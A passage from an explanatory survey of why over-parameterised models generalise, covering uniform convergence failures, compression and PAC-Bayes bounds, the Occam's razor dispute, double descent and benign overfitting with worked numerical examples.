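$B$ is the largest norm of any input, $d$ the number of layers, $h$ their width and $n$ the number of training examples. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score, $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can stretch its input, and $\Delta$ measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

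Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, test error fell to 37% of its earlier value and the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds grew because the product of the stretch factors rose in proportion to $n$, which outweighed the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator. The bounds scaled better with training set size when batches were larger. Still, a bound that rises when the error falls cannot be tracking the cause of the error. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are enormous, but even they shrink as the training set grows.

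### A classifier that fails on its own data reversed

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part $x_2$ consists of $D$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $32/D$, unrelated to the label, so its squared length is about 32. The number $D$ is much larger than $n$.

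Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which adds $y_i x_i$ to the weights. The result is

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_{2,i}$$

The classifier labels an input correctly if its score, multiplied by the correct label, is positive. The signal always contributes $2nu\cdot 2u = 4$ to this product. On a training example, the noise contributes another 32, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which has a squared length of 32. On a new input, the noise is nearly at right angles to $w_2$, and with $D = 1{,}000n$ it contributes about 0, give or take 1.

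| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier fits every training example and gets only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. But if we multiply the noise part of every training example by $-1$ and keep the signal and the label, it gets all the altered examples wrong.

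This defeats uniform convergence even for the smallest useful class, which contains only the models that training produces on typical datasets, all with a risk close to zero. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every model in the class on all but a small fraction of datasets, which the theorem allows to be as large as a quarter. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero, so leaving out a quarter of all datasets keeps at least half of the pairs of a dataset and its reversal intact. For any intact pair, the class contains the model trained on the original, which has a risk near zero but an error of 100% on the reversal. The largest gap between risk and error on a dataset is therefore close to 1, and the bound is vacuous.

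The vector $w_2$ records the training set but has almost no effect on new inputs. It is also why bounds based on the size of the weights fail here. The weight vector has a length of about $6\sqrt{n}$ and the margin stays at about 36, so the usual bound, which is proportional to the length divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt{n}$, stays the same however much data there is.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjectured that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large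 scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training points.

### Attempts to rescue uniform convergence

The theorem covers only two-sided uniform convergence, which requires a model's error on a sample to be neither much higher nor much lower than its risk. The linear example fails in the harmless direction, because the model does worse on the reversed dataset than on new data. Vapnik's key theorem requires only that the error on a sample not be much lower than the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation, but note that existing proof techniques yield two-sided bounds and are hard to make one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

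Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a stand-in $Q$ for the trained model $f$, and split the gap into three parts:

$$R(f)-\hat{R}(f) = [R(f)-R(Q)] + [R(Q)-\hat{R}(Q)] + [\hat{R}(Q)-\hat{R}(f)]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. The paper illustrates this with a learner that labels every string of bits correctly except the mirror images of its training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. With 40-bit strings and 1,000 examples, the learner is wrong on fewer than one string in a billion, but it is wrong on the whole mirrored dataset, so uniform convergence fails as before. The stand-in forgets the first 20 bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. Its average risk is the same, but its chance of error on a mirrored training input is only about one in a million. The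 paper's theorem then bounds the average gap at about 0.7%.

For regression with noisy labels, their stand-in is the minimum-norm fit to the same data with the noise removed. Computing this fit requires knowing the noise, so the method helps to analyse why a learner works but cannot certify a particular trained model.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, restrict the class to models that fit the given sample perfectly. This excludes the linear counterexample, because a model that misclassifies the whole reversed dataset does not interpolate it. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, they proved that every interpolator with weights no longer than $B$ has a risk of at most

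$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n}$$

where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Fitting noise requires longer weights. Under certain conditions on the inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator has a length of at most about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{n/\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}$, where $w^*$ are the true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Putting this in place of $B$ gives

$$\left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n}}\right)^2$$

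If $\sigma$ and $\|w^*\|$ are both 1 and the average squared length of an input is a hundredth of $n$, the bound is 1.21, compared with a Bayes risk of 1. As the ratio of average squared length to $n$ shrinks, the bound approaches the Bayes risk. In this setting the capacity term reflects the amount of noise in the labels, because the length of the weights depends on the noise. *Fit without fear* had called it hard to see how a capacity term could do this.

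The result holds for linear models with Gaussian inputs, and the constant in $\gamma$ may be as large as 66, so it describes a limit and does not give a useful number for an ordinary sample. It also uses the fact that the training error is zero. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that a common type of bound must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm fit. Koehler and colleagues point out that it rules out only bounds that use neither the training error nor the noise level.

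Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) proves that the generalisation gap is small if training keeps dampening the effect of replacing one example. But it also shows that some regressions interpolate noisy data harmlessly even though no such guarantee can hold for them.

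### Charging a model for its description

A different kind of bound judges each model separately. Before seeing any data, an analyst gives every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, called a prior, such that all the weights add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the risk of a fixed model exceeds its training error by $\epsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The analyst sets this chance equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solves for $\epsilon$, which gives models with more weight a narrower margin. The chances of failure add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model therefore satisfies

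$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. If no description in a code is the beginning of another, we can give a model with a $C$-bit description the weight $P(h) = 2^{-C}$, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $C\ln 2$. Wilson explains that, in practice, $C$ can be the size of the compressed file that stores the network, with a small extra term of $2\ln C$ to mark where the file ends.

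Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training examples and compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. At 95% confidence, its risk is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000\ln 2 + \ln 20}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.236$$

so its error rate on new data is below about 24%.

Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than the full list. With ten classes, a network that fits all 50,000 labels therefore takes about $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits to describe, and the bound is 1.07, which guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, the description length differs between the network that learned and the one that memorised, although both have the same architecture and training error.

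The bound is much less informative when a network learns a rule and also memorises some wrong labels. Suppose 8,000 bits describe a rule that gets every true label right, and the network must also store which examples are mislabelled and the wrong label for each. The same calculation gives the following bounds.

| Wrong labels | Bayes risk on equally noisy data | Bits needed | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
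| 0% | 0% | 8,000 | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 47,000 | 57% |
| 20% | 20% | 76,000 | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 120,000 | 91% |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the rule alone has a training error of 20% and a bound of 44%, compared with a bound of 73% for the network that also memorised the noise. Like SRM, the bound favours giving up some fit, and it cannot explain why memorising noise sometimes does no harm.

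PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the 1990s, extend the idea to a distribution $Q$ over models. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and $P$, which measures how far $Q$ departs from the prior. If 1,024 models have equally long descriptions and work equally well, choosing among them at random saves 10 bits compared with specifying one of them. The bound then applies to the average risk of those models.

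### How tight the bounds are for real networks

An ordinary network file is far too large for this method. The small Inception network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, which gives an error bound of 1,900%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network in 2017, an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended the approach to much larger networks by compressing them after training, but described its bounds as "far from tight". Its bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing.

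In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to be compressible. They restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, so that a much shorter list of numbers determines every weight. They then rounded those numbers to a few distinct values and compressed the result. Their best MNIST bound came from a network that took up 0.38 kilobytes.

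| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior built from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% figure for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. The guarantee is valid, but its prior comes from training a network on part of the data. The bound penalises only further changes to that network, and measures its error on the rest of the data. Lotfi and colleagues found that the network barely changed further, so the bound amounts to measuring error on held-out examples. That works for any model, including a lookup table, and does not explain why a network predicts well. They therefore argue that the bounds relevant to the explanation are those with a prior fixed in advance,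 and for CIFAR-10 that bound is 58.2%.

Those looser bounds do respond to structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for every size of slice. On the original CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected network of the same size. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's.

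The bounds apply to the compressed network, not to the ordinary one that engineers would use. In the linear example, the classifier without $w_2$ has a short description and a good bound, but the trained one also contains a long record of noise. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for the trained classifier too. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

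*Position* (2025), a critique of measures of generalisation, objects that such bounds become tight partly by accepting a high training error for the compressed network, so they may measure the quality of the compression rather than explain why the original network works. It also objects that the complexity term hardly changes as the training set grows. This second objection is weaker, because the description of a fixed rule doesn't get longer as more examples follow it.

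For language models, the loss is usually the number of bits of surprise per token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features active inside it instead of by its weights. With a sample of 200,000, it bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary and 7.37 measured on the sample. The bound is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165. With a sample of 32,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is higher than the loss from a uniform guess.

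*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that improves as models grow, provided that their training data grow in proportion. The number of parameters per token then stays roughly constant, while the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights reduces accuracy less. However, as Wilson notes, many language models are not over-parameterised, so these bounds do little to explain how a network can fit all its training data and still generalise.

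A prompt takes far fewer bits to describe than a network. But 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 still take about 780 bits, and with only 100 examples the bound exceeds 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds by using priors that give more weight to prompts likely to suit the task.

### Soft biases and the dispute over Occam's razor

Wilson holds that these old frameworks already explain why over-parameterised networks generalise, and that nobody needed to rethink generalisation. The central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some models that does not exclude the others. The example is a polynomial of high degree, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, trained with the penalty

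$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

which makes high powers of $x$ more expensive than low ones. Take $\gamma = 10$ and two data points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The line $y = x$ costs 10, while the curve $y = x^{10}$ costs 10 billion. The cheapest perfect fit is close to $0.9x + 0.09x^2 + 0.009x^3 + \dots$, which costs 9 and stays within 0.03 of the line between the two points.

In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind fitted pure noise perfectly but gave reasonable curves for structured data. A penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, for three different target functions and every size of training set. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no trained network, also fitted CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still predicted reasonably well, though its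 predictions worsened steadily as more labels were random. These examples show that a model's ability to fit noise doesn't mean it will predict badly, and that this isn't peculiar to neural networks, but they don't show that networks generalise for the same reason. Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty deliberately, while a network's bias comes from its architecture and training.

The penalty also helps only if it suits the data. If the true relationship were $y = x^{10}$, the fit through the two points would predict 0.47 at $x = 0.5$, where the correct value is 0.001.

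Sterkenburg and colleagues base their objection on this dependence. The classical theorem connects the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap, whatever the data. The newer explanations rely on the "simplicity" of individual models, meaning properties such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to good generalisation. In their view, calling a preference for such models "Occam's razor", after the principle of preferring simpler explanations, makes an assumption about the data look like a general rule of method. They argue that the compression bounds are tight only when models that are compressible under the chosen prior happen to fit the data.

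Taken literally, the claim that no such theorem exists is too strong. The countable-hypothesis bound is a theorem about individual models, and it holds for every data distribution. But it does not depend on simplicity in any ordinary sense. An analyst could assign a one-bit description to a wildly irregular function, and if that function then fitted all 50,000 labels, its risk would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds because at most $2^C$ models can have a description of $C$ bits, so a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. This is the classical argument about small classes, and Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that Wilson's version is essentially SRM.

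Wilson is therefore right that we can check after training whether a network has learned or memorised, at least when it compresses well and the labels are clean. If a network has a short description, its generalisation gap is small without any further assumption about the data. Low risk also requires that some model with a short description fits the training labels. No theorem can guarantee this, and for random labels no such model exists. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this part of the explanation concerns the data. The classical theory has the same limitation, since a small class may contain no good model.

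The assumption also includes the choice of code. Translating descriptions from one programming language to another changes their length by at most a fixed amount, but a change of 8,000 bits would be as large as the whole description used for the 24% bound.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that the explanation needs structure in the data, and they take the compressibility of networks trained on real images as evidence of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible sources of this structure, including how people collect and label data. They also discuss Batterman and Woodward's argument that photographs have statistical regularities, such as similar patterns at different scales, which deep networks are well suited to find. Researchers can test such an account one domain at a time, and it need not hold for every kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues' finding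 that the simplicity bias of ordinary ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

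## Why can test error fall again after a model is large enough to fit everything?

On the classical trade-off curve, test error falls and then rises as models grow. If the models keep growing after they can fit every training example, test error often falls a second time. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, called this shape "double descent". Test error peaks close to the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model fits all its training examples.

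Their simplest case was linear regression on MNIST digits. They turned each image into a list of random features (sinusoidal functions of the pixels with fixed random frequencies), and regression found a weight for each feature. Where many sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they used the set with the smallest sum of squares. With 10,000 training digits, the threshold for an exact fit was 10,000 features. As features were added, test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features it fell below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

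Networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, there were 40,000 targets to fit, and the threshold lay at about 50 hidden units, where a network has about that many weights. The same count for ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, gives a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks have. Belkin and colleagues concluded that the classical curve suits such networks better. The count is only a rough guide, because a network can rank the right class first without matching all thousand targets for an image.

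### Model size, training time and amount of data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in modern networks. They changed 15% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a random wrong class, then trained versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in width for 4,000 passes over the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where training error approached zero, and then fell again. With the original labels, test error on CIFAR-10 reached a plateau instead of a peak. A peak appeared even without changed labels on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and in translation with transformers.

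Test error can also fall, rise and fall again while a single network trains. This happened with a wide ResNet-18 trained on data with 20% wrong labels, where the rise came as the network got close to fitting the training set. For medium-width networks, which could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose, and for the smallest networks it fell throughout training. None of the settings tested without label noise showed a second fall during training.

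More training data can also raise test error at some model sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 or 18,000 samples. The larger set generally gave better results, but fitting it takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moved towards larger models. Some model sizes that were well past the peak with 4,000 samples were close to it with 18,000, and models of these sizes translated worse when trained on the larger set.

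To cover all three cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches about zero training error. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. They conjectured that test error may rise only when the number is close to the size of the training set. Consistent with this, adding label noise, augmenting the data and enlarging the training set all moved the peak in test error towards larger models. The conjecture is loose because they set "about zero" at 10% error by rule of thumb and could not predict how wide the critical range would be.

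### One fit at the threshold, many beyond it

Linear regression shows why test error is highest at the threshold. Suppose the inputs are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the true relationship is $y = x_1$, and every label contains noise. Then the average excess error on new inputs equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

Suppose the true weight is 1 and the only training example has $x_1 = 0.1$ and a noise of 1, so that $y = 1.1$. A model with one weight fits this example exactly only when $w_1 = 11$, which gives an excess error of $(11 - 1)^2 = 100$. The error is large because fitting the noise means dividing it by the small input 0.1.

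A second example, with $x_1 = 1$ and the same noise, gives $y = 2$. No single weight fits both examples, so the second constrains the fit. Least squares gives a weight of 2.09, with an excess error of about 1.2.

A second weight also restrains it. Suppose the earlier single example has another input number, $x_2 = 1$, which has nothing to do with $y$. Every pair of weights with $0.1w_1 + w_2 = 1.1$ now fits perfectly, and the shortest is about $(0.11, 1.09)$. Its excess error is about 2, although it fits the same noisy label exactly, because the model can now fit the noise without a large weight.

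The same reason applies to models with thousands of weights. At the threshold, there is usually some direction in which the training inputs barely vary, and the only perfect fit divides the noise by that small variation, which makes the weights large. Extra features allow other perfect fits, so the shortest weight vector that fits the labels gets shorter. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with random ReLU features, the length of the weight vector, scaled to allow for the number of weights, was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. The curve was also smoother with 4,000 features.

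Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the same happens in deep networks, where a network just large enough to fit the training data has to distort its whole function to fit a few wrong labels. They found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near this threshold, as expected if each network's errors depend largely on how it happened to fit the data.

### A formula for the simplest case

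Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve for uncorrelated features of equal variance. Let $\gamma$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, and $r^2$ the signal strength, meaning the squared length of the true weights. As both numbers grow with their ratio fixed, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit approaches

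$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for } \gamma<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{for } \gamma>1\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, all of the excess error comes from noise, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Above the threshold, some of it also comes from missed signal, because the fit is a weighted sum of $n$ training inputs and can capture only a share $1/\gamma$ of the signal. The part from noise shrinks as the fit spreads the noise over more weights. With a noise variance of 1, the formula gives these values.

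| Parameters per example | Excess risk, signal strength 1 | Excess risk, signal strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 5 |

The last row helps show that a second descent does not prove a model predicts well. At signal strength 1, the error falls tenfold between 1.1 and 10 parameters per example, but a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero does slightly better. Adding parameters only shrinks the fit towards the zero predictor. At signal strength 5, the over-parameterised fit beats always predicting zero once $\gamma$ exceeds 1.25. Its error is lowest, about 3.5, near $\gamma = 1.8$, then climbs towards 5, whereas a model with half as many parameters as examples has an excess risk of only 1.

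The formula also covers the case where more data hurts. For a model with 100 weights and signal strength 1, the excess risk rises from about 1.5 with 50 examples to 9 with 90 and 10 with 110, then falls to 1 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines how risk changes as the number of examples grows while the number of features stays fixed.

Large models can have the lowest test error under other assumptions about the features. If a small model lacks some of the features that determine the labels, adding features supplies the missing signal, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold. Hastie and colleagues also analysed features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each extra feature then adds information about those quantities, and error beyond the threshold can keep falling however many features are added. Belkin,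 Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, contrasted the many weak features common in machine learning with scientific work, where researchers often choose a few features carefully.

### Tuned regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared error. In the example with one input of 0.1 and a label of 1.1, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ reduces the weight from 11 to 0.11 and the excess error from 100 to 0.8. The model no longer fits its training example, but it predicts slightly better than a model that always outputs zero.

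For uncorrelated features, Hastie and colleagues proved that ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of parameters to examples and every signal strength. When the model lacks some relevant features, tuned ridge regression has its lowest error at about as many parameters as examples, where the unpenalised fit is at its worst. Engineers can find a nearly optimal penalty by leaving out one example at a time and testing on it. When a very large number of features reflect a few hidden quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolation does no worse than tuned ridge regression.

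Early stopping has a similar effect in deep networks. Most of the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment, though one remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, describes double descent as occurring in training without early stopping or regularisation. However, weight decay of arbitrary strength may not remove the peak. A convolutional network trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels still showed a peak over both model size and training time.

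### The dispute over measuring capacity

The curve was observed before it was named double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues saw it in minimum-norm regression on artificial data as they varied the number of examples. Opper and colleagues proved a first theoretical result the following year, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data much like those of Belkin and colleagues. Some of the early studies found no peak for linear support vector machines, which maximise the margin, so the peak also depends on the loss.

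In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) questioned whether the double descent curve contradicts the classical one. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on models other than neural networks, starting with decision trees. Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, after which they could add parameters only by averaging several trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The peak lay exactly where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

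Curth and colleagues found a similar but less visible switch in linear regression. The minimum-norm fit is equivalent to summarising all the features in $n$ directions and then fitting one weight to each. Up to the threshold, every new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond it, the number of fitted weights stays at $n$, and new features only improve the directions. The researchers again moved the peak by fitting fewer directions while still adding features, and they produced several peaks by alternating between adding fitted directions and adding features.

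They then replaced the raw count of parameters with an effective one. All of these models predict a weighted sum of the training labels. If $s(x)$ is the list of weights that the model gives to the $n$ labels when it predicts for input $x$, the effective number of parameters on $m$ new inputs is

$$\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|s(x_j)\|^2$$

A classifier that averages the five nearest of 10,000 examples gives each of those five a weight of 1/5, so it has $10{,}000 \times 5 \times (1/5)^2 = 2{,}000$ effective parameters. In the regression example, the model with one weight has 100 effective parameters and the model with two has 0.99, because the first multiplies its single noisy label by a much larger factor. Test error for trees, boosting and linear regression returned to the classical U shape when plotted against this measure.

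This only partly settles the matter for those methods. Vapnik's capacity is a property of a class of models and is fixed before anyone sees the data, while the effective number of parameters depends on the training inputs and, for trees, on the labels. So although the test error curve is U-shaped again, a small effective number does not give the guarantee that a small VC dimension does. The effective complexity defined by Nakkiran and colleagues also takes training into account, but it keeps rising beyond the interpolation threshold, so test error plotted against it still shows double descent.

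Curth and colleagues deliberately left open whether their explanation applies to deep networks. A wider network might combine two kinds of growth, as the regression does, but their analysis doesn't show that it does. Double descent is also not the usual outcome in deep learning. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error most often just fell as networks grew, and that the peak appeared when the researchers added label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of increasingly large language models and vision transformers generally show no peak. A somewhat larger network can do worse than a smaller one near the threshold, but few engineers will see this with ordinary training.

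### The second fall during training

Test error can fall a second time during training simply because a model learns some things faster than others. Suppose a model has two weights, each with a true value of 1. It learns one weight 100 times as fast as the other, but from noisy data, so the final value of the fast weight has an error variance of 1. It learns the slow weight from clean data, so the final error variance is zero. When a weight has covered a fraction $a$ of the way from zero to its final value, its expected squared error is $(1-a)^2 + a^2v$, where $v$ is the error variance of the final value. With $a = 1 - e^{-t}$ for the fast weight and $1 - e^{-t/100}$ for the slow one, the total error of the two weights is as follows.

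| Training time $t$ | Fast, noisy weight | Slow, clean weight | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test error rises while the fast weight fits its noise and falls once the slow weight has been learned. Stopping at the first minimum would give a worse model than training to the end. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) analyses linear models of this kind, with noise and weights that learn at different speeds.

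Researchers disagree about what the second fall in test error means in deep networks. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that most of the examples a network memorises late in training have correct labels, and attributes the second fall to general patterns that are hard to learn. By contrast, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a non-standard training recipe. The paper compares a network with a fresh linear classifier trained on the output of the network's last hidden layer. The fresh classifier did better on clean labels, so the network's final layer was making poor use of what the earlier layers had learned. Those earlier layers deteriorated while test accuracy was dropping, and during the recovery the wrong labels came to dominate the changes to the final layer. The whole pattern vanished without label noise, which is why the paper faults the recipe.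 This result agrees with the earlier experiments, but how unusual the recipe is depends on how many wrong labels real datasets contain.

Label noise is probably not the only trigger for a second fall in test error. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated collisions into four classes. Test loss fell twice when the class sizes were as unequal as in the full simulation, but not when they were balanced. The unequal dataset was also nearly nine times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class imbalance.

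Whether test error falls a second time can depend on the network. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. All three learned the correct labels first and eventually fitted the wrong ones about equally well. Only the seven-layer network showed a second fall, which began after about 7,000 passes through the training data. The other two showed none in a million passes. In the seven-layer network, the internal signals for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class had separated, and the researchers suggest that this lets a network store wrong labels without disturbing its other predictions. The five-layer network separated them to a similar degree but its test error did not fall again, so separation alone cannot explain the second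 fall.

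## When can noisy labels be fitted exactly without harm?

A model that fits every noisy label can still predict well if the noise barely affects its output away from the training inputs. One way is for the model to follow the true relationship except in a tiny region around each wrongly labelled example. When inputs have many dimensions, a model can also fit the noise using directions along which new inputs hardly vary.

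Theorists call overfitting benign if a model fits noisy training labels exactly and its excess risk still tends to zero as the dataset grows. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines it as a property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the dimension and the amount of noise may change with the number of examples. Theorems about benign overfitting therefore describe trends, and a single model trained on a finite dataset always has some remaining error.

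### Confining a wrong label to a spike

A crude example is to add a lookup table to any good model. When an input exactly matches a training input, the program returns the stored label, and otherwise it returns the model's answer. This program fits every wrong label, but if new inputs never exactly repeat training inputs, it has the same risk as the original model.

A kernel smoother can do nearly the same without a separate table. It predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on nearby examples:

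$$\hat f(x) = \frac{v_1 y_1 + \dots + v_n y_n}{v_1 + \dots + v_n}, \qquad v_i = K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ turns a distance into a weight, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how far the average reaches. With an ordinary kernel, the smoother averages out the noise and fits no label exactly. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, used the kernel $K(u) = \|u\|^{-a}$ for $\|u\|\le 1$ and zero otherwise. Its weight grows without limit as $x$ approaches a training input, so the smoother returns exactly the training label at that input.

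Suppose the training inputs are evenly spaced along a line and the smoother averages over 50 neighbours on each side. One example has the wrong label 1, and all the others have the correct label 0. With $a = 0.49$, the smoother makes these predictions near the wrong label.

| Distance from the wrong label, as a share of the gap to the next example | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 |
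| 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |

The prediction falls by about half within a thousandth of the gap, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule returns the wrong label up to the midpoint on either side. The nearest-neighbour rule also interpolates, but its risk does not approach the Bayes risk because it never averages over several labels.

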